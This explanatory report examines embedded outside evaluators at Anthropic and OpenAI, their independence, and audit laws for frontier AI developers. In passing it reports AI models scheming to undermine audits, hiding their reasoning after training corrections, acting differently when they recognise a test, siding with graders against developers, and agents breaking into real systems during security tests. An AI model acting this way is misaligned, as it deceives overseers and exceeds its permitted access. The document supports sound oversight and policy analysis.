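The model could also deceive the auditors. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought there were at least a few months left before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. That minimum has now passed. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments makes it less reassuring to assume that the company is honest, because its managers could tell the auditors everything they know and still be wrong about the model. The conclusion doesn't show that models can defeat an audit.

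Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in July that outsiders should examine training as well as the finished model, because a harmful tendency might appear partway through training and then become hidden. For example, a developer might notice a model reasoning about how to cheat and train it on better-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them, the model may have learned to hide its reasoning rather than to stop cheating. Apollo wants access to intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs.

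MINT Research reports one Apollo experiment on versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier one. The training run included no safety training, and Apollo had trained the versions further for the experiment, so these numbers don't measure how a product behaves. They show that testing one version can reveal little about another. Apollo hopes to do such assessments, which gives it an interest in the proposal.

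AAL-1 already includes tests of several versions of a model, and AAL-2 adds samples of training logs, so the scale could accommodate much of what Apollo wants. But auditors would have to look at the right stages of training, which a small sample could easily miss.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that no existing audit proposal tests whether the people involved understand their own systems. This will matter more as AI does more of the research. An AAL-2 auditor can interview the engineers who approved a model's training, but the interviews will be of little use if AI agents designed the training and the engineers can't explain it.

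## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations. These evaluators can see far more than outsiders who test a model through the customer interface, but they depend on the company they are judging for desks, computers and most of their evidence.

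### The September pledges

Both companies made their promises after their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

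In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. They would study the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the proposal whether or not other companies followed.

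OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on September 12, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarizes the relevant commitment as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably meet this commitment by having a laboratory test a finished model for a week, so the Accord, at least as summarized there, requires less than Amodei and Altman promised. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

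### METR, Accenture and SecureBio at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that the METR team had started work. The six evaluators have roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, and they use Anthropic's hardware and offices.

METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see that material on the public's behalf.

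METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts access and tokens (free use of the companies' models). In August, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Amodei promised "ongoing" access, so METR's presence is meant to be long-term. But Anthropic made the promise voluntarily, and Gyges argues that the company could remove METR at any time.

Anthropic has a different deal with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture but said in the announcement that pooled or government funding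 would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may pass that test. It would fail the stricter test in IEEE 1012, because Anthropic controls at least part of the budget for the work.

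### What METR made of the August risk report

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before its staff began working inside the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a more recent example. METR published it on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but the three reviewers had started under older terms and didn't have that access. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

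Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on this and divides the argument into eight claims. Most of them concern one of three things:

- **What the models can do:** They are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
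- **What the models tend to do:** The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- **What would stop them:** Monitoring and other safeguards would be likely, or in the worst case "somewhat likely", to prevent a catastrophe.

Each part can make up for weakness in the others. A badly misaligned model is less dangerous if it can't hide what it does, and the ability to hide actions is less dangerous in a model with no tendency to misbehave.

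Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker support than it seems, because the reason METR found most convincing will become less convincing as models improve. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Readers who remember only that METR agreed might apply the conclusion to next year's models, for which it could be wrong.

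The internal report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Someone who had only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring, however carefully they read.

Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR said it made only minor changes after getting Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. An unused veto can still affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while writing.

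The August report also includes an assessment by a second reviewer, Claude, of the evidence about the risk from Anthropic's models. Claude might catch an inconsistency, but few reviewers would have less technical independence.

### Deeper access and more redactions

On November 5, METR published what it called a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This time Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

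METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

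In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company would presumably rather not have outsiders publish the second conclusion, so its publication is some evidence that METR can report unwelcome findings.

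METR saw much more for the November reports than for the October review, but it could show readers less of what it relied on. This may be hard to avoid, since the deepest access reveals the most confidential material. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about evidence that readers can't see. Because readers have to trust METR's judgment, its independence matters more when its access is deeper.

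Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a different approach in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. Cotra wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could form their own views on the hard scientific questions. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies, and companies could learn safety methods from one another.

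Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some trade secrets, but the November assessment still fell well short of Cotra's ideal. Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because details of how one company uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same. But withholding those details also benefits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't judge how much of the redacted material was dangerous to share.

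### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each of the four organizations its own subject:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
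| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of intermediate models, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

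(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and the developer's software rewards the results it prefers.)

The agreements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR, and at least two have end dates. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, whereas Brundage and colleagues expect even a moderate-assurance audit to take months.

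OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, but METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

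Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the full, unredacted findings. NASA's checkers similarly report to a safety office at headquarters.

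Under another, more worrying term, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its team will have access to at least one. If the team found that the internal model deceived testers and the released model didn't, the public would read only about the released model.

Apollo can publish two reports, one of which covers internal use. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

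Suppose an engineer mentions at lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for gaps in the records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and the records were unclear, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that the engineer might be wrong, but it gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence a company would least want published.

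Goodfire's role differs in that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some results. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

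Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

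OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to people not on the list.

The critics are right about the gap. Transluce has every reason to present its access favorably, yet it says that access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that it had not done what Altman promised.

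### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some of the critics' concern about employees comes from OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which it had announced five weeks earlier, on October 9. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

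The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show who is right. A company that lets outsiders in needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and an employee who breaks those rules could do real damage even with good intentions. But whichever account is true, other employees may become more cautious because they can see that colleagues who dealt with an outside evaluator lost their jobs. At Boeing, some employees who knew about problems with MCAS never told the FAA.

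OpenAI's November list of employees approved to talk to Apollo could help or hurt. Employees on the list should have less to fear because they clearly have permission. An employee who is not on it can't report something troubling to Apollo privately, since Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before the conversation can continue. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the November conditions unacceptable.

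### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

METR's critics worry more about its relationships than its access. A month before METR's team started work, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was not independent, had too few people and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some AI company staff. Gyges's first argument is that an accountant with relationships like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Someone who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as conflicted, and so might someone whose boss had.

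Gyges also traces METR's funding. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, supported the organization that METR split off from. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient but received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million that METR raised this year, it makes up about 14 percent.

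The free tokens are a more direct link. When a company lets an evaluator use its models for free, as OpenAI did for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, it pays for part of the evaluator's work. METR can't easily avoid this, because evaluators have to run a model to test it. But a company could limit the size of an investigation by providing fewer tokens.

METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR has six people at Anthropic, about a sixth of its staff, and also has work to do at OpenAI. The new funding should let it hire more people, but Gyges is surely right that a team of this size can't watch everything Anthropic does.

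METR's openness about its ties answers part of the criticism. Readers know about the friendships and the tokens largely because METR disclosed them, and they can discount its conclusions accordingly. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict. An evaluator may find it hard to write that a friend's team has been careless, and may go easy on them without noticing. Social ties are also hard to avoid in such a small field. OpenAI has protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its evaluators, but these address job changes better than shared friendships.

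METR's conclusions are better evidence about its independence than its social ties are. It publicly questioned Anthropic's monitoring, found the August report inadequate for ruling out misalignment and suggested that a warning threshold might already have been crossed. These findings count against the strongest version of Gyges's argument. But they don't show what METR might have written without those ties, and in both reviews it still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

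Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts across the field about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### What outsiders miss when they test a finished model

Evaluators who want to work inside AI companies argue that this is better than testing only the final version of a model shortly before its release, as they often did until recently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three general reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

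First, a model can be dangerous while only the company is using it. It might start running on the company's computers without authorization, or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently during it.

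Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees. It also considers "meta-transparency" essential, meaning the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI granted it that right, but Apollo accepted much less access than an employee has. Apollo's argument also shows the problem with Transluce's terms, since the results Transluce can't publish are those for models used only inside OpenAI.

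Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, but other evidence supports it. METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found more vulnerabilities at OpenAI, also in three weeks. Nobody could have found these vulnerabilities by sending questions to a public chatbot.

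Preparing for an outside evaluator can also help a company find incidents it missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during security tests, and found three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

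METR didn't discover the fourth break-in, so the episode provides little evidence about METR's skill. But it fits what Air Force representatives told Leveson's committee in the 1990s, that a capable outside team pushes developers to do better work.

These results are stronger evidence for deeper access than for independence. Anthropic's own employees might have found the same vulnerabilities if the company had given them three weeks to attack its monitoring. Independence mattered more afterward, because outsiders could tell the public that the weaknesses existed.

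Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An AI company has good reason to make evaluators use company devices, even though this gives it more control over the evaluators.

### Which of IEEE 1012's forms do these arrangements resemble?

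By the definitions in IEEE 1012's annex, three of the new arrangements would get roughly these grades for independence:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Conditional | Conditional | Nearly rigorous |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Conditional | Conditional at best | Minimal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Conditional | Conditional, with tighter limits | Nearly rigorous |

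None of these evaluators built the models, and they bring their own expertise, but their technical independence is conditional because they rely heavily on the developer's systems and records. IEEE 1012 calls for checkers to test most shared tools before trusting them. Anthropic's missing transcripts illustrate the risk, since an evaluator who had used the company's first search would also have missed the fourth break-in.

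Managerial independence is also incomplete. METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, but Anthropic can remove the evidence for them. OpenAI decides who joins Transluce's team and what they can see. Accenture's grade is a guess because, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the partnership, there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

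METR and Transluce score better on financial independence because they take no cash from the companies. Only the free computing they receive keeps them from a rigorous grade. Accenture scores worst because the company it is evaluating pays it.

Apollo would get about the same technical and managerial grades as Transluce. It has already worked with OpenAI to test the company's methods for preventing deceptive behavior, so it may have to judge techniques it knows well and has opinions about. Goodfire would get lower grades, because OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to change the models.

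The word "embedded" is misleading here, because IEEE 1012 uses it for checkers who are the developer's own staff. METR's staff aren't employed by the developer and can criticize the company's whole argument for safety. They are much closer to the integrated form, in which outsiders work beside the developers. The risk in that form is that checkers start to think like the developers, and it is greater for evaluators who are already friends with the people they are checking.

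The match is still imperfect, because the integrated form includes rigorous managerial independence, which neither AI company has granted. Accenture's arrangement is more like the modified form, in which a main contractor picks the checkers, but it lacks the separate budget that the form requires. Goodfire's arrangement is closest to the internal form, even though its staff are outsiders.

The standard also assumes that someone other than the developer, usually a customer, wants the results and can act on them. But Anthropic and OpenAI invited their own evaluators and decide themselves what to do about the findings. As Gyges complained, METR has no enforceable power over Anthropic beyond publishing.

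Neither company has tied evaluators' depth of access or independence to a rating of how much harm a particular model could do. OpenAI came closest when it picked its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to examine, since larger runs may produce more capable models. But it gave METR no more independence than a less dangerous run would have warranted.

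## Audit laws for frontier developers

METR and the other evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there at the companies' invitation. But starting in January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It is the first state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's and New York's safety laws for frontier developers don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

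The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit requirements start later, which gives the AI safety community roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

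### Who needs an audit in Illinois

A company needs an audit if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Neither condition measures how much harm the model could do. The act does define "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do one of three things:

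- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

But this definition determines what the company has to plan for, while the company's revenue determines whether it needs an auditor. A company with $600 million in revenue needs an audit even if its model appears harmless. One with $400 million doesn't need an audit even if its own staff believe that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, though it still has to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents.

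Revenue and computing power are only rough measures of danger, but they are hard to dispute. If the duty to be audited depended on how dangerous a model was, someone would have to rate the danger first. Boeing's rating of MCAS shows what can go wrong when a company rates its own product and would benefit from a low rating.

### What the auditor checks

From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The auditor checks whether the company complied with this part of the act.

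That is mostly verification. The act requires the framework to describe the company's danger thresholds but sets no minimum for them. A company might promise extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. Even if biologists thought the safeguards should start much earlier, an auditor who confirmed that the company had applied its threshold faithfully could still report full compliance.

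A company also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so promising more increases its legal risk. The act partly offsets this by requiring companies to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, which lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standards.

The auditor must look beyond the framework itself. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to enforce it. It must also describe any material deviations from the act's requirements, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

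The act doesn't require deeper audits for companies with more dangerous models. Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can restrict note-taking and make them do all their reading on its premises. The act doesn't specifically mention interviews with staff or tests of the models, so one auditor might insist on both while another might settle for documents.

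### How competent and how independent?

The act's wording on auditors is weaker than Kalkar and colleagues' summary of it, especially on financial independence. They summarize the act as requiring auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies.

Auditors must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but Kalkar and colleagues report that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet. Illinois doesn't license auditors either, so in practice the developer decides who is competent.

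The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the results. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it may not cover one that also earns large consulting fees from it.

These auditors would have no financial independence as IEEE 1012 defines it, because the developer controls their budget. The developer can also replace a strict auditor after a year, and the audits of factories in Gujarat showed how auditors may behave when their clients choose and pay them.

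### What follows a bad report

The auditor gives its full report to the company, not the state. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. By contrast, the people who check nuclear weapons software for the Air Force report directly to the Air Force's Safety Center.

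An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequences. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the act does not require the company to make them or let the state suspend a model because of the findings. The attorney general can sue a company that has broken its own framework, made a materially false statement about it or failed to have an audit. Nobody else can sue under the act. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

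Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost at least as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation, so a company might save nothing by complying. The bad publicity would probably worry the company more than the fine.

### Other laws and proposals

Most of the alternatives are voluntary or have not become law:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom or what it covers | Depth and independence |
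|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Same audit for all; developer picks and pays an outside auditor |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Organizations that want state designation as verifiers | No duty to be audited; verifiers must show independence |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors, who must register by 2029 | No duty to be audited |
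| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | AI systems whose owners volunteer | State sets risk standards and approves up to five verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; sponsors are revising it | Developers, in tiers set by computing power, revenue and AI spending | More checks for the largest; licensed verifiers for them |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Audits twice a year by licensed verifiers |
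| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in Congress; Anthropic plans to revise it | Government acts only on an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators need no license |
| European Union code of practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | General-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

Under California's SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. The law may still help other states, which could later require audits by organizations that California has already approved.

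Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer for verification by letting a company whose system passes use the result as evidence if someone sues it, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Companies with riskier products face more lawsuits, so they have more to gain both from verification and from finding a lenient verifier. Ohio lawmakers have proposed a voluntary license that would let each verification organization choose which risks to assess, and Virginia is studying whether it needs such organizations.

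In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a federal center that would license verification organizations, one of which large developers would have to retain. The revenue threshold is the same as in Illinois, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state laws for three years. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the preemption a "non-starter". In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act.

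Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control would kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government would also have to prove the risk to a court. Proving that a danger is imminent requires very clear evidence, so the government might be unable to act even on a worrying evaluation.

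The European Union's code of practice ties its requirements more directly to risk. Companies can choose to sign it as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by not searching very hard. The code also calls for closer scrutiny of greater risks, but it doesn't set fixed levels like those in IEEE 1012.

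### How the FRONTIER Act links checks to risk

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer than the Illinois law to scaling its checks to the consequences of failure. Two House committees received it on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). According to Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026), the bill's sponsors had released a revised outline by late November, but Congress had not passed any law on frontier AI.

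The July text has two tiers for developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual audit of whether the developer follows its framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed organization of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

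The assessment is closer to validation than anything in the Illinois law. The licensed organization also decides how often to report, at least once every six months, based on the "nature, severity, and evolution" of the catastrophic risks. A new official in the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

A developer's tier still depends on its revenue. A start-up with no sales could spend $5 billion on a dangerous model and avoid both kinds of check. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not make that company subject to either check.

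The bill is stronger on managerial independence than the Illinois law. A licensed organization would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, much as IEEE 1012 recommends, and the government could see the unredacted version. Applicants for a license would have to prove that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. But the developer would still choose which licensed organization to hire.

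The bill gives these organizations mixed incentives. They could lose their licenses if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had warned about the problem and recommended adequate fixes. But victims of a catastrophe couldn't sue them except for willful misconduct. This immunity may persuade more firms to enter the market, since few could afford to pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. It also makes losing a license the main penalty for careless work, and that depends on the government's willingness to revoke it.

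An unfavorable assessment would have greater consequences than an unfavorable audit in Illinois. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix the problems, and the organization would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's release, its development or its use inside the company. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary renewed it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

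The hardest part may be the standard that the organizations would have to apply. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each was. On a simple reading, a model that should bring $100 billion in benefits could have a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe and still pass:

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

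If the chance were 3 percent, the expected loss would be $150 billion and the model would fail. Evaluators have no good way to tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one, and the Pentagon left probability out of its software grades because of a similar difficulty. The standard also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is very useful, whereas an integrity level depends only on what could go wrong.

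The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers, and the official summary names the Illinois law as one of its targets. If Congress passed the July text in 2027, the Illinois audits might never start. Large developers would instead have to undergo a federal audit within a year, under a requirement with very similar wording.

### A fund to pay the auditors

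Under the Illinois law and both of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals, the developer hires its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to banks buying credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency didn't give a bundle of mortgages the top rating, the bank could go to another agency. Investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

They propose that developers keep paying for evaluations but lose the power to choose who does them. A law would require each company to pay into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex assessments. A fund administrator, whom neither the companies nor the evaluators could help govern, would run each evaluation roughly as follows:

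1. Qualified organizations bid by submitting a plan with the questions they would ask, the methods they would use and the evidence they would need.
2. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, and only then compares prices.
3. The company may object to the committee's choice because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick someone else.
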